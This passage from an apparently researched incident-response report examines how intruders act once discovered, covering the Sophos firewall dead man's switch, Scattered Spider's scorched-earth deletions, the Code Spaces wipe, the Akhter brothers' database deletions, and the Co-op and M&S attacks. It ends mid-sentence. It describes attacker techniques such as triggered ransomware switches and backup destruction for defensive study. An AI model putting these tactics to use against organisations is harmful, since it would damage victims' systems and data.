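Although they had stolen much of this data before the announcement, they were still using it for extortion, which is the part of the business that brings in money, so they had not retired. The message may have been meant to reduce police attention, or it may have been a joke.

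Farewell announcements deserve little weight because a group loses nothing by making one or going back on it. Flame's operators gave up servers, domains and access to their victims without announcing it. Scattered Spider did go quiet some months after its farewell message, but the arrests of its members are a more plausible cause.

### Who leaves, and where they go

Public exposure alone does not explain which intruders leave. It was enough to make the operators of Flame and Careto leave, but the GRU officers kept trying to get back into the Democrats' networks after the DNC announced the hack, and the spies in Barracuda's email devices became more active. The GRU officers and the Barracuda spies wanted something from particular victims that they could not easily get elsewhere, and they still had a realistic chance of getting it. The officers also wanted to influence an election that November,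 so pausing for a few years, as Careto's operators may have done, would have defeated their purpose.

An intruder is most likely to leave when researchers have exposed all its tools at once, when it has no spare footholds, or when other victims would serve it just as well. The last condition applies to most thieves. A ransomware crew forced out of one company can attack another the same week, with the same tools and the passwords it has already bought. Its departure ends the danger for the first company, unless it has already copied the data, but does little to protect anyone else.

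Spies are more likely to return to the same victim. The Latin American organisation was apparently as useful to Careto in 2022 as it had been in 2013. Evicting the spies gives such a victim time, perhaps years, to replace old servers, change its secret keys and find out what else is connected to its network. The value of that time depends partly on what the spies have already taken. After Microsoft found Midnight Blizzard, the group's most damaging step was to get into source code and internal systems, using information from emails it had already taken.

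## When do intruders who are noticed destroy systems?

The spies who fought to stay in their victims' networks mostly left the data intact because they wanted to keep reading it. An intruder that no longer expects to stay has less reason to be careful. It may keep administrator rights for minutes or hours after it learns that the defenders have noticed it, and with those rights it can delete years of an organisation's work in a few commands.

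Intruders have at least four reasons to destroy things at that point:

- Revenge or pressure: the intruder wants to hurt the victim, or to show that refusing to pay has a price.
- Slowing the responders: people who are busy restoring systems have less time to look for footholds.
- Removing evidence: wiping a machine destroys its logs along with everything else.
- Carrying out a threat prepared in advance: a dead man's switch does its harm when somebody removes the intruder's access or files, even if the intruder is asleep at the time.

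One deletion can serve several of these purposes, but what the intruder deletes gives some clue to the motive. An intruder that deletes customers' data and leaves the logs is probably not trying to hide. The motive also affects what defenders should do, because evicting an intruder quickly can stop a vengeful one from doing damage but may set off a dead man's switch.

### The switch in the Sophos firewalls

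In April 2020, attackers broke into firewalls made by the British security company Sophos, using a flaw the company didn't yet know about. A firewall stands between an organisation's network and the internet, so controlling one makes it easier to attack the computers behind it. The attackers infected about 81,000 firewalls, according to the Justice Department's *China-Based Hacker Charged for Conspiring to Develop and Deploy Malware*. Axios' *U.S. sanctions, charges Chinese hacker for infecting firewalls* reports that this took three days and that more than 23,000 of the firewalls were in the United States.

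Sophos's own analysis, by Brandt (2020), in *“Asnarök” Trojan targets firewalls*, shows how the infection worked:

1. The attackers slipped a one-line command into the firewall's database. It made the firewall download an installation script from a web address that imitated Sophos's own.
2. The script started a chain of downloads that ended with a program for stealing data held on the firewall, including user names and encrypted passwords.
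3. The script also altered one of the firewall's own start-up scripts. Whenever the firewall started, the altered script created an empty marker file in a temporary folder and began the downloads again.
4. Finally, it installed a small checking program that looked for the marker file. If the file was there, the program did nothing. If the file was missing, the program would download a further script from a different website and run it.

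The checking program was the dead man's switch. The firewall empties its temporary folder whenever it restarts, so a missing marker file meant that someone had restarted the device and had probably also removed the altered start-up script.

Brandt's follow-up report, *Asnarök attackers twice modified attack midstream*, describes the trigger in two slightly different ways. In one, restarting an unrepaired firewall was enough. In the other, somebody also had to remove the altered start-up script, which would otherwise put the marker file back, but overlook the checking program. Both could be right if the checking program sometimes ran before the start-up script.

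When Sophos first examined the switch, the website it pointed to wasn't responding, so the switch had nothing to set off. Sophos sent out its repair within two days of discovering the attack. In the hours that followed, the attackers put a script on the website that led to a program called "hotfix", also Sophos's word for its repair. The program would have listed the computers behind the firewall, picked out those running Windows and used EternalBlue, a well-known attack on old versions of Windows, to install the Ragnarok ransomware.

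The attackers then seem to have noticed that no firewalls were downloading the ransomware. They replaced the data-stealing program with the ransomware in the part of the infection that needed no restart. The order of events is clear, but Brandt infers the attackers' reasoning from the changes they made.

### Why the repair defeated both versions

Sophos's repair closed the flaw and deleted the attackers' scripts and programs without restarting the firewall, so the temporary folder was not emptied and the switch was not triggered. Later restarts were safe because the repair had deleted the program that checked for the marker file.

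The second version also failed. The attackers could replace the data-stealing program on their server with ransomware, but a repaired firewall no longer contained the scripts that downloaded files from that server. They couldn't put the scripts back because the repair had closed the flaw they had used to get in. Sophos also blocked the attackers' web domains and later took control of several through legal process.

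Sophos could easily have triggered the ransomware by removing only the altered start-up script and then telling its customers to restart their firewalls. An administrator who had heard about the attack and restarted an infected firewall as a precaution might also have triggered it.

The damage would still have been limited, because EternalBlue as the attackers used it could not infect Windows 8.1 or Windows 10. Only networks with older, unpatched computers were at risk. Firewalls remained exposed for longer if their owners had turned off automatic updates, but the Justice Department says the encryption attempts failed.

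### Had the attackers planned this?

US prosecutors have charged Guan Tianfeng, who worked for Sichuan Silence, a Chinese company that has provided services to the Ministry of Public Security. They allege that he and his co-conspirators modified their malware because Sophos was repairing the firewalls, and that they designed the new version to encrypt files if a victim tried to remove it. No court has tested these allegations, and Guan is unlikely to face trial unless he leaves China.

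Brandt's findings suggest that the attackers had planned more of it beforehand. The checking program was part of the original infection. Before the attack began, the attackers had also registered the web address it pointed to, which contained "ragnarok", the name of the ransomware. They had probably chosen the ransomware in advance and held it back until somebody interfered.

Their purpose is harder to work out. The ransom note gave email addresses but asked for no particular sum. Encrypting computers behind the firewalls might have brought in some money, distracted from the theft of passwords or punished people for repairing their firewalls. The switch could not have discouraged anyone from making the repair, because the attackers never told anyone about it. For the same reason, no secret dead man's switch can protect an intruder's access, though it can still do damage.

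This case also counts against the timing model's prediction that spies will avoid destruction. Prosecutors describe the hacking as indiscriminate, and most of the 81,000 firewalls presumably belonged to organisations no intelligence service cared about. The attackers would have lost little by wrecking networks they had never meant to spy on for long. By contrast, the Chinese group that hacked Barracuda's email devices chose a few valuable victims and fought to keep its access to them.

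### Scattered Spider drops its concealment

In late May 2025, Scattered Spider broke into an unnamed company, according to an account by the security company ReliaQuest, summarised in The Hacker News (2025). A caller posing as the chief financial officer persuaded the help desk to reset the officer's login. The intruders already had the officer's date of birth and last four Social Security digits.

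From that account the group spread through the company's cloud services and its own machines. It took over two more accounts, reached the system that manages the company's virtual computers and copied a database of employees' passwords. It also took more than 1,400 secrets from a vault for the company's most sensitive passwords. Leyden's (2025) report for CSO Online, *Anatomy of a Scattered Spider attack*, adds that the intruders gave themselves rights over the company's email and used them to watch senior employees' inboxes, which helped them stay ahead of the security team.

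The intruders stopped trying to hide once the security team detected them. In what ReliaQuest calls a "scorched-earth" strategy, they deleted groups of rules from the company's firewall in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The firewall blocks any traffic that no rule allows, so the deletions cut off legitimate connections and disrupted the company's business.

Meanwhile, the two sides were fighting over the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in the company's Microsoft account system. Anyone who holds it can remove other people's rights, so neither side was secure while the other still had it. The struggle ended only when Microsoft restored the company's control.

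Leyden reports that the intruders stole some sensitive data but that their likely plan to deploy ransomware "never came to fruition". The plan is inferred, but the inference is reasonable because the group has used ransomware so often.

The order of events is good evidence that discovery caused the destruction. The group had worked quietly until then, and it was reading the email of people who would have known about the response. The firewall rules could not have incriminated the intruders and had no resale value, so the group most likely deleted them to slow the responders down. Anger may also have been a motive. However, all published versions of the story come from a single write-up by a security company, which had good reason to choose a dramatic case.

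It is a little surprising that the intruders did not launch ransomware instead, since they had access to the system that managed the virtual computers, where the group usually strikes. Perhaps the responders had cut off that access by then, or the ransomware wasn't ready. Deleting firewall rules required only rights that the intruders already had. An intruder who is days away from delivering a payload can therefore still do serious damage at once.

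### Code Spaces, 2014

Code Spaces, a company that stored programmers' code, lost its business within a day to an intruder who had only partial access to its systems. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reproduces the notice the company posted on its website.

On 17 June 2014, an attacker flooded the company's servers with traffic, which happened to it quite often. This attacker had also got into the control panel for the company's Amazon cloud account and left messages there with an email address. When the company wrote to the address, the attacker demanded a large fee to stop the flood.

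The company found that the intruder had not been able to log in to any of its machines, which required private keys the intruder did not have. It then tried to take back the control panel by changing the passwords. The intruder had created several spare logins in case this happened. When they saw the company's attempt, they began deleting things from the panel, apparently at random.

By the time Code Spaces regained control, the intruder had deleted all its stored disk copies and file storage, the templates for its machines, and some of the machines and their disks. The episode lasted about 12 hours. Some customers' code survived on the live system, but without its backups. The intruder had also partly or completely deleted the off-site backups. The company announced that it could not afford the repairs and refunds and would cease trading.

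The intruder could not read the data on the machines but could delete the machines through the control panel. In most organisations, destroying a system requires different rights from using what is in it, and an intruder may get the rights to destroy it first.

Unlike the other intruders here, the one at Code Spaces had announced itself. During the attack, it learned that the company was trying to lock it out instead of paying. Deleting the data ended any chance of a ransom from Code Spaces, so the deletion makes sense as revenge, or possibly as a way to make future victims take the threat seriously. The company says the intruder acted on seeing the recovery attempt. The company could only infer this from the timing, but the spare logins show that the intruder expected such an attempt.

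### The Akhter brothers, 2025

The twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for Opexus, a contractor that supplied software to more than 45 US government agencies and stored data for some of them. Both had served prison sentences for computer crimes. Officials at one agency learned of their criminal records and warned the company, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025). On 18 February 2025, the company fired both brothers in an online meeting.

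They were employees, not outside intruders, but their case shows what can happen when people with powerful access learn for certain that they are about to lose it. The times below come from the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026).

| Time on 18 February | What prosecutors describe |
|---|---|
| About 4:50 p.m. | The company dismisses the brothers and disables Sohaib's account and remote connection |
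| 4:55 | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb connects |
| 4:56 | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database and then deletes it |
| 4:58 | He deletes a database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security |
| 4:59 | He asks an AI tool how to clear the logs after deleting databases |
| 5:14 | Sohaib says the authorities will probably raid the house, and Muneeb says he will clean up |
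| 5:44 | Muneeb asks the AI tool how to clear all the logs on a Windows server |
| 5:52 | By now he has deleted about 96 databases |
| 6:22–6:28 | He copies about 1,805 files of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to a USB drive |

Three days later, somebody working with the brothers reinstalled the operating systems on both of their company laptops, which erased what was on them.

Muneeb deleted a database about every 35 seconds for almost an hour. He asked about the logs three minutes after he started, which suggests he mainly wanted to hurt the company and thought of the evidence only afterwards. Prosecutors say the brothers used the AI tool when they didn't know the commands, so they had probably not prepared the attack in detail. But hiding evidence may have been part of the motive from the start, because Muneeb had already been misusing passwords from one of the government systems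 and an investigation could have uncovered that.

Opexus had closed Sohaib's account but missed Muneeb's. Both brothers tried to connect in the same minute, but Sohaib could do nothing from his account. Admin By Request, which sells access-control software, says on its blog that while Muneeb was deleting data, Sohaib emailed dozens of federal employees about security weaknesses at Opexus. If so, closing his account stopped him from damaging the databases but not from trying to hurt the company in other ways.

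Accounts differ on when the deletions began. Mandiant, which investigated for the company, found that Muneeb deleted one database and then 33 more during the meeting with human resources staff. Bloomberg saw Mandiant's report, which is quoted in *Virginia twins arrested for conspiring to destroy government databases* (2025). According to the indictment, the first deletion came about six minutes after the dismissal. Both accounts can be true if the meeting continued for several minutes after the brothers were told they had been dismissed.

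The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* reports that Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, and lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December. In May, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and two other charges, according to the department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*.

### Wipers as cover for theft

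Some thieves destroy systems before anyone notices the intrusion, so that the victim will be too busy to spot the theft. In May 2018, thieves took about $10 million from Banco de Chile through SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. At about the same time, a wiper disabled some 9,000 of the bank's computers. The bank's general manager later said it had first treated the incident as a virus and then found strange transfers. In October 2017, thieves tried to move about $60 million out of Far Eastern International Bank in Taiwan. They also released ransomware inside the bank's network, and investigators suspected that the ransomware was a diversion.

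Thieves who steal by bank transfer need to delay the bank only briefly. Banks can often stop or reverse a fraudulent transfer if they act quickly, but their chances fall sharply once somebody has withdrawn the money from the receiving account. Besides causing this delay, a wiper destroys records of how the thieves got into the payment system. But everyone at the bank will notice when thousands of computers stop working, so a wiper is useful only once the transfers are under way.

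These thieves had made the wiper part of their plan and would presumably have used it whether or not anyone was suspicious. The bank cases therefore provide little evidence about whether being noticed makes an intruder destructive, although they do show that thieves can find destruction useful.

Thieves who want a ransom can do similar damage. Digital Watch's *Storm-0501 wipes Azure data after ransomware attack* reports that a criminal group called Storm-0501 copied a victim's cloud data, then deleted the originals and the backups so that the victim could not recover. An investigator who saw only the list of deleted items might not be able to tell that attack from the one on Code Spaces. A single attack may also have more than one motive. The British Library concluded that its attackers had destroyed servers both to hinder recovery and to cover their tracks.

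### How common is this?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of intrusions that end in destruction. In a series of surveys starting in 2018, the security company Carbon Black asked incident responders about intruders who fought back or destroyed systems. A survey of this kind can't provide that share, though people sometimes quote Carbon Black's results as if they did.

The main problem is that the share of responders who have seen destruction can be much larger than the share of intrusions that involve it. Suppose that 2% of intruders destroy something and that a responder handles 20 cases in the period the survey covers. The chance that the responder sees at least one destructive case is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With 60 cases it would be about 70%. So a survey could find that a third of responders, or even most of them, had recently seen destruction when only 2% of intruders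 destroyed anything.

The respondents' cases are also unusual because companies tend to call in outside responders when an intrusion is serious, and destruction is one thing that makes it so. An intruder who leaves quietly after a blocked login may never appear in a responder's caseload.

Even a proper count of destructive intrusions would not show when intruders destroy systems because they know they have been noticed. It would include the bank wipers, Storm-0501's deletions and wartime sabotage, any of which may have had nothing to do with discovery.

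Published cases don't give a rate either. At Barracuda's customers, the Democratic Party, the State Department and Microsoft, the intruders knew they had been noticed but apparently did not wipe systems. ALPHV encrypted MGM's hypervisors, but encryption was its payload. The Sophos attackers, Scattered Spider, the Code Spaces intruder and Muneeb Akhter turned to destruction or tried to, but they are well known largely because they did.

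The honeypot trials at least had a comparison group, and in Smith's trial, the messages barely changed how often intruders deleted files. But those intruders had little reason to be angry, because they lost nothing when the messages appeared.

The one condition common to the destructive cases is that the intruder still had access. When Scattered Spider, the Code Spaces intruder and Muneeb Akhter did their damage, defenders had cut off only part of that access or had not yet managed to cut off any. The Sophos attackers, who lost everything on a repaired firewall at once, failed. This pattern is partly true by definition, since an intruder with no access can't delete anything. It would be more useful to know how many intruders who were aware of the response and still had administrator rights chose to leave the victim's systems intact. The Russian hackers who fought the NSA over the State Department's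 email may have been among them.

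## How much damage does an interrupted attack do, and can it be undone?

Cutting off intruders' access limits what they can still destroy. But disconnecting systems also does damage, and the intruders may already have taken something the victim can't get back. In April 2025, hackers attacked two British retailers, Co-op and Marks & Spencer (M&S), about a week apart. The same people claimed both attacks, and Co-op interrupted the attack on it at an earlier stage, so comparing the two is useful, though imperfect.

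### Co-op pulls the plug

On Friday 25 April, somebody posing as an employee of Co-op, a member-owned group that runs food shops, answered several security questions and got the employee's account reset. The intruders began misusing the account about an hour later. Rob Elsey, Co-op's technology chief, says in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the record of a parliamentary hearing, that its defences raised the alarm within minutes. Staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts, and by Sunday they had restricted remote access.

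The intruders still had a foothold. The following Thursday, software inside the network tried to contact one of their websites, which Elsey took for an attempt to fetch ransomware. Co-op's defences blocked known hostile addresses, but machines in that part of the network were contacting about 4,000 websites a minute. Staff could not be sure the block covered every hostile site, so they cut off all communication from that part of the network. They then found that the intruders had spread to several "main controllers", presumably the servers that control who can log in. Staff kept the cutoff in place for about a week, rebuilt some 40 key pieces of equipment and restored service after around 14 days.

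It is unclear whether Thursday's attempt was an early strike or the next step in the intruders' plan, but they were certainly annoyed that it failed. The BBC's *'They yanked their own plug'* quotes what they wrote to the broadcaster. They said that "Co-op's network never ever suffered ransomware" and complained that the company had "yanked their own plug". They also accused Co-op, which has no listed shares, of "torching shareholder value".

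Co-op and the hackers agree that the ransomware never ran, and the hackers had no obvious reason to invent a failure. But they disagree about how long the intruders had been inside. The hackers boasted of having spent "a while" in the network, but Elsey said about an hour passed between the reset and the alarm. Tidy confirms in *A letter from the M&S hackers landed in my inbox* that the hackers had real customer data, but warns that they could be lying about other things.

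### What happened at Marks & Spencer

Intruders got into M&S on 17 April by impersonating someone, and a third party was also involved. M&S noticed them two days later, on Easter Saturday. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the same Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the company didn't hear directly from the intruders for about a week, and that such attackers have already compromised the victim's systems by the time they make themselves known.

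M&S has never plainly said that the intruders encrypted its files. But Norman said he believed that DragonForce, a ransomware service, had taken part, and security experts told the BBC that it was a ransomware attack. M&S also shut down many of its own systems, and its managers said that more than half were unaffected even at the height of the attack. Since both companies shut down systems themselves, the damage probably differed because Co-op noticed the intruders much sooner and the ransomware apparently ran only at M&S.

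| | Co-op | M&S |
|---|---|---|
| First access to detection | About an hour | Two days |
| Ransomware | Blocked before it ran | Apparently ran |
| Recovery | Service back after about two weeks | Online orders back in June, click and collect in August, nearly all systems by November |
| Personal data taken | Names, addresses, contact details, dates of birth | May include phone numbers, home addresses, dates of birth |
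| Estimated loss of profit, with one-off costs | £107 million | Up to about £440 million before insurance |

The recovery dates for M&S come from its *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025). According to press reports, the intruders copied the data of 6.5 million Co-op members. The hackers had claimed 20 million customers, but Co-op had not confirmed that number when Jackson (2025) reported it in *UK Supermarket Avoided Ransomware Because ‘They Yanked Their Own Plug,’ Hackers Say*.

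### Comparing the losses

The press often quotes losses of £206 million for Co-op and £300 million for M&S, but Co-op's figure is lost revenue and M&S's is lost profit, so the figures don't show that the M&S attack was about one and a half times as costly. A shop that fails to sell a £10 shirt loses £10 of revenue but less than £10 of profit, because it still has the shirt or never had to buy it. Co-op's figure also covers only the first half of 2025, according to BusinessCloud (2025).

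Co-op (2026) estimates that the attack reduced full-year revenue by £285 million but margin by only £86 million, about 30p for every pound of lost sales. The lost margin and £21 million in one-off costs add up to £107 million.

Norman's £300 million was a forecast, before deducting insurance and other savings. M&S's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) shows that the combined operating profit from food and from clothing, home and beauty actually fell by £312 million. The company separately spent £131 million on responding to the attack. Insurers paid back £100 million of the total of about £443 million.

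The £443 million is too high as a measure of the attack's damage, because new taxes and packaging charges cost M&S more than £50 million in the first half of the year alone. Co-op's £107 million is probably too low for a fair comparison, because it leaves out customers who changed their habits during the disruption and were slow to return. M&S therefore lost perhaps three or four times as much as Co-op, although its sales were only about 30% larger.

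Consumer spending data also suggest that M&S did worse. Average daily spending fell by 22% at M&S while its online shop was closed and by 11% at Co-op over the first 30 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*. Because these periods differ, the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

Co-op's quick reaction explains only part of the difference. M&S made about a third of its clothing and home sales online, and it lost all of those online sales for weeks. Later in the year it had to discount the summer clothes that nobody could order in May. Co-op had put its online shop, its payments and several of its businesses on separate parts of the network, while M&S had old systems that were hard to separate. Even without ransomware, M&S would probably have lost more than Co-op from the same intrusion.

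Interrupting an attack can also be expensive. Transport for London stopped its intruders before they could encrypt anything, but still spent £29 million on recovery. Co-op attributes its £107 million cost to restricting its own systems. Whether containment was worth the cost depends on what the ransomware would have done. In Norman's experience, any partly successful attack leads to weeks of rebuilding, whatever the victim does.

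### How often do victims stop an attack?

Sophos, whose firewalls were targeted in the failed ransomware attack in 2020, also commissions a large annual survey of victims. For *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a research firm questioned 2,158 IT and security managers in 17 countries early this year. All worked for organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous 12 months. Sophos sells firewalls and a monitoring service, so it benefits when early detection looks valuable.

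The respondents said their organisations had stopped 41% of the attacks before encryption. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks and demanded money without encrypting anything in another 2%. The share of attacks in which data was encrypted had fallen from 76% in the 2023 survey to 50% in 2025 before rising again. The survey doesn't report how many of the stopped attackers had already copied data, so the stopped attacks weren't necessarily harmless.

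Noticing an attack before the payload runs is often not enough to stop it:

| When the firewall identified the attack | Share of attacks | Attackers encrypted data |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ransomware ran | 61% | 50% |
| Afterwards | 32% | 65% |
| Never | 7% | 71% |

Half of the surveyed victims whose firewall spotted the attack in time had their data encrypted anyway. Some victims probably didn't read the alert until it was too late, and some attackers may have rushed to finish. The survey data can't separate these two explanations. They also don't show that the firewall prevented encryption in the other half, since an organisation with a well-run firewall probably has better defences in general.

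About 55% of victims recovered within a week and 83% within a month, while only 3% took more than three months. The median cost, excluding any ransom, was $375,000, but a minority of very expensive cases pulled the average up to $1.7 million. These figures include the attacks that victims stopped. M&S, with about 50,000 people using its systems, was far larger than any organisation in the survey, and it took longer to recover than almost all of them.

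### What good backups are worth

Of the victims in the 2026 survey whose data attackers encrypted, 66% used backups to recover it and 48% paid the ransom. Some did both, and only 2% got nothing back. The 2026 report doesn't compare victims who lost their backups with those who kept them, so the best figures are older. Adam's *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* analyses Sophos's early 2024 survey of 2,974 victims. Attackers tried to compromise the backups in 94% of cases, and 57% of those attempts succeeded.

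| | Backups compromised | Backups intact |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers encrypted data | 85% | 52% |
| Victim paid to recover data | 67% | 36% |
| Median cost of recovery | $3 million | $375,000 |
| Fully recovered within a week | 26% | 46% |

Sophos presents the median cost as eight times higher when attackers compromise the backups, at $3 million rather than $375,000. The 2026 report sorts costs into brackets, and these medians are almost certainly bracket midpoints, because $3 million is halfway between $1 million and $5 million and $375,000 is halfway between $250,000 and $500,000. If so, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 20.

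These victims also fared worse for reasons other than losing their backups. As Adam acknowledges, an organisation that protects its backups badly probably protects other things badly. But losing backups would plausibly raise the cost too, because a victim with intact backups can wipe its machines and restore its data, while one without them must pay for a key that may not work on every file or rebuild from whatever it can find.

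### Recovery denial

Ransomware groups increasingly attack whatever the victim would need to recover. Mandiant calls this "recovery denial" and describes three main targets.

Attackers work out where the victim stores backups, then delete the copies in the cloud and encrypt those on local machines. In some cases they have also disconnected the victim's virtual machines from the backup system.

Attackers also target identity services, the systems that check passwords and decide what each person may do. An attacker who controls them can create administrator accounts that keep working after everybody has changed their passwords, and can lock the defenders out of their emergency accounts.

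Attackers also target the software that manages virtual machines because it lets them disable many machines at once. Victims then have to "pay or rebuild", as Kutscher puts it. Scattered Spider often uses this method, and Kutscher names Akira and Qilin among the ransomware groups that used it in 2025.

An early strike will usually reach fewer machines than the attacker hoped, but it can still do most of the harm of a full attack if it hits machines that the others depend on. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers and a hurried intruder encrypts 100 ordinary laptops. Staff can replace the laptops over a few days while everyone else keeps working. If the intruder instead encrypts the login servers and deletes the backups, the attack may affect only a dozen machines, but nobody can use the rest properly until the company rebuilds its login system.

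An intruder may not need to run a payload to cause damage. Co-op's attackers encrypted nothing, but staff could no longer trust the domain controllers and had to rebuild them.

Interrupting an attack helps most if it happens before the intruder has sabotaged the backups. In the nine-day attack of March 2025, evicting the intruder on the eighth day would have saved the backup jobs. But deletion is quick, and at Code Spaces the intruder needed only access to a control panel. An intruder who still has such access when they learn of the response can strike early and also block recovery, with little delay.

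Whether the damage can be undone depends mostly on whether the victim has a backup that none of the intruder's accounts can reach. Mandiant recommends keeping offline or unalterable copies of the most critical systems, along with a separate, clean environment in which to restore them. A victim with such copies loses mostly time and money, even after a destructive exit by an administrator, but without them even a small attack can do permanent damage.

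### What nobody can restore

Systems are the most recoverable of the things an attack damages. M&S had almost everything working again within about seven months, and Co-op's market share has recovered to or above its earlier level in every part of its business.

Defenders who stop an attack before the intruders encrypt anything may still be too late to prevent data theft. Co-op kept out the ransomware but lost its members' personal details. Transport for London also lost customers' details. This is probably typical, because ransomware groups tend to copy data before they encrypt it.

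Some stolen data, such as a date of birth, can't be made useless by changing it the way a password can. Paying criminals not to publish the data doesn't solve the problem either, because the victim can't check that they have deleted every copy. When MPs asked Norman about ransoms, he said companies have to ask what they would get for the money if they have to rebuild anyway. He would not say whether M&S had paid.

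Lost time can't be recovered either, though its effects vary widely. M&S threw away more food than usual because staff were allocating stock by hand. Co-op's legal business stopped taking new clients for a while, and its funeral business went back to paper but held every funeral as the families wanted. Insurance can cover lost sales, as it partly did for M&S, but the insurer then bears the loss.

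The response is hard on the people who carry it out. Norman said some of M&S's security staff slept three hours a night or not at all. In the 2026 Sophos survey, 29% of the organisations whose data attackers had encrypted reported staff absences caused by stress or other mental health problems, and 21% had replaced the leaders of the security team.

In a hospital, delays can injure or kill people, as Owen Flowers acknowledged before his arrest. Restoring records from backups a week later doesn't undo the harm to a patient whose urgent test result arrived too late. Disconnecting systems to contain an attack carries the same danger, because doctors lose access to records just as they would if the attacker had encrypted them. Co-op could accept two weeks of poorly stocked shelves to avoid something worse, but a hospital would need a working substitute for each disconnected system to make the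 same choice safely.

### The attacks that go missing

Published cases probably make interrupted attacks look more destructive than they are. Co-op's general counsel told MPs that the company is "subject to cyber-attacks every single week". Hardly any of these become public, presumably because hardly any succeed.

Even a careful study of the retail attacks left out the mildest one, which a study of harm should ideally include. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a ‘Category 2 cyber hurricane’, say UK experts* describes as a body set up by the insurance industry, put the joint cost of the M&S and Co-op attacks at £270 million to £440 million. It left out Harrods, the London department store, for lack of information, as ITPro's *Financial impact of cyber attacks on UK retailers laid bare* reports. The hackers claimed to have attacked Harrods too, but the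 store suffered little disruption.

This kind of omission can distort the record badly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 intruders learn that the defenders have noticed them, and 50 of them destroy something. If 80% of the destructive cases become public, since customers notice when a company stops working, but only 5% of the others do, the public record will contain 40 destructive cases and about 48 non-destructive ones. A reader would conclude that nearly half of discovered intruders turn destructive, when the true share is 5%. The published cases of destructive exits, such as Scattered Spider's, must have been subject to some similar selection.

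The Sophos survey is less affected by the problem because its data come directly from victims, not from published cases. But it includes only organisations that knew they had suffered a ransomware attack. Defenders who remove an intruder on the first day may never learn that the intruder planned to use ransomware, so the true share of attacks that defenders stop is probably higher than 41%.

Some serious attacks are missing too. Norman said he had reason to believe that two large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them. Tidy notes that silence from a ransomware gang normally means the victim has paid. Victims who pay quickly and recover quietly may therefore be under-represented. That would be another reason the published cases look worse than the average, since they include more of the victims who refused to pay or couldn't recover.

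Missing evidence can also inflate the theft figures. When the logs have been wiped, the victim often can't show which files the intruder copied. Mandiant says such organisations may have to assume the worst and disclose a larger theft than actually took place.

Undetected intrusions don't appear in any record. Attackers announced themselves in only 14% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, and a spy who copies data and leaves has no reason to tell anyone. Other undetected intruders mistook a routine block for discovery and reacted in the least harmful way possible, by leaving before anyone looked at the alert. Researchers can look for such departures on honeypots, but a company wouldn't know there was anything to count on its own network.

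Norman wants the law to require large companies to report "material" attacks to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. That would reveal some serious attacks that are now hidden. But failed or abandoned attacks would rarely count as material, so the reports would leave out most cases in which little harm followed discovery.

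## Should defenders expel an intruder at once or prepare in secret?

Defenders who find an intruder must choose a response without knowing how often discovery leads intruders to do harm. They can block what they have found immediately, but if they have missed a foothold, the intruder keeps its access and knows it has been noticed. Or they can keep quiet while they look for other footholds, then remove them all at once, which gives the intruder more time to steal data or launch its payload. Official guidance has mostly warned against acting too soon, while some ransomware response companies worry more about acting too late.

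### The case for secrecy

The US government's #StopRansomware Guide, published by CISA, warns that intruders may monitor a victim's activity and messages to find out whether anyone has detected them. It tells victims to isolate machines in a coordinated way and to communicate by phone or another channel outside the network. Otherwise the intruder may spread further to preserve its access, or launch ransomware widely before the victim can take the network offline. The guide stresses coordination more than delay, and if several systems seem to be affected, it recommends disconnecting the whole network at once, at the switches that link the machines.

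The cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States go into more detail in CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020). They warn that a hasty response can push an intruder into hiding its tracks or doing more damage, "like detonating ransomware". Their list of common mistakes includes:

- Blocking the intruder's servers too early. The intruder can cheaply set up new ones, and the defenders can no longer watch the old traffic.
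- Resetting passwords too early. The intruder probably has several, and can switch accounts, create new ones or forge login tickets.
- Visiting or probing the intruder's servers, which may alert whoever runs them.
- Repairing machines before copying their memory and logs, which destroys evidence of what the intruder did.
- Discussing the response on the network that the intruder has broken into.

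CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2023) adds that defenders should not upload the intruder's malware to a public analysis service, where the intruder might look for it. They should also phone the users of compromised machines instead of emailing them.

Some steps in evicting an intruder can't be rushed. If the intruder may have taken over one of the servers that check logins on a Windows network, defenders have to change the password of the account used to sign everyone's login tickets. They must change it twice, because the account also keeps its previous password, and they must wait for the first change to reach every login server before making the second. If they skip a step, the intruder may still be able to forge tickets.

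The five countries' advisory gives no cases or figures, so it doesn't show how often a hasty response provokes an attack. It does sometimes happen, as at Code Spaces, where the intruder began deleting data when the company changed its passwords. The return of spies after eviction is evidence that defenders often miss footholds, but the spies mostly went back to spying, which is a much less urgent danger than ransomware.

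### The case for speed

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards agency NIST, tells organisations to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. It warns that an intentional delay to watch an intruder steered into an isolated environment "can be dangerous" because the attacker could gain more access or break into other systems. The same reasoning applies to other delays. The guidance also suggests letting security software carry out some containment automatically, but cautions that a superficial search for other affected machines may let the intrusion continue there indefinitely.

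The main evidence for speed comes from Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network-equipment company Cisco. It reviewed cases from January 2023 to June 2025 in which intruders had taken the usual steps towards a ransomware attack, such as stealing administrators' passwords, but had not encrypted the victim's network. It doesn't say how many cases there were. For each one, it judged what had stopped the attack:

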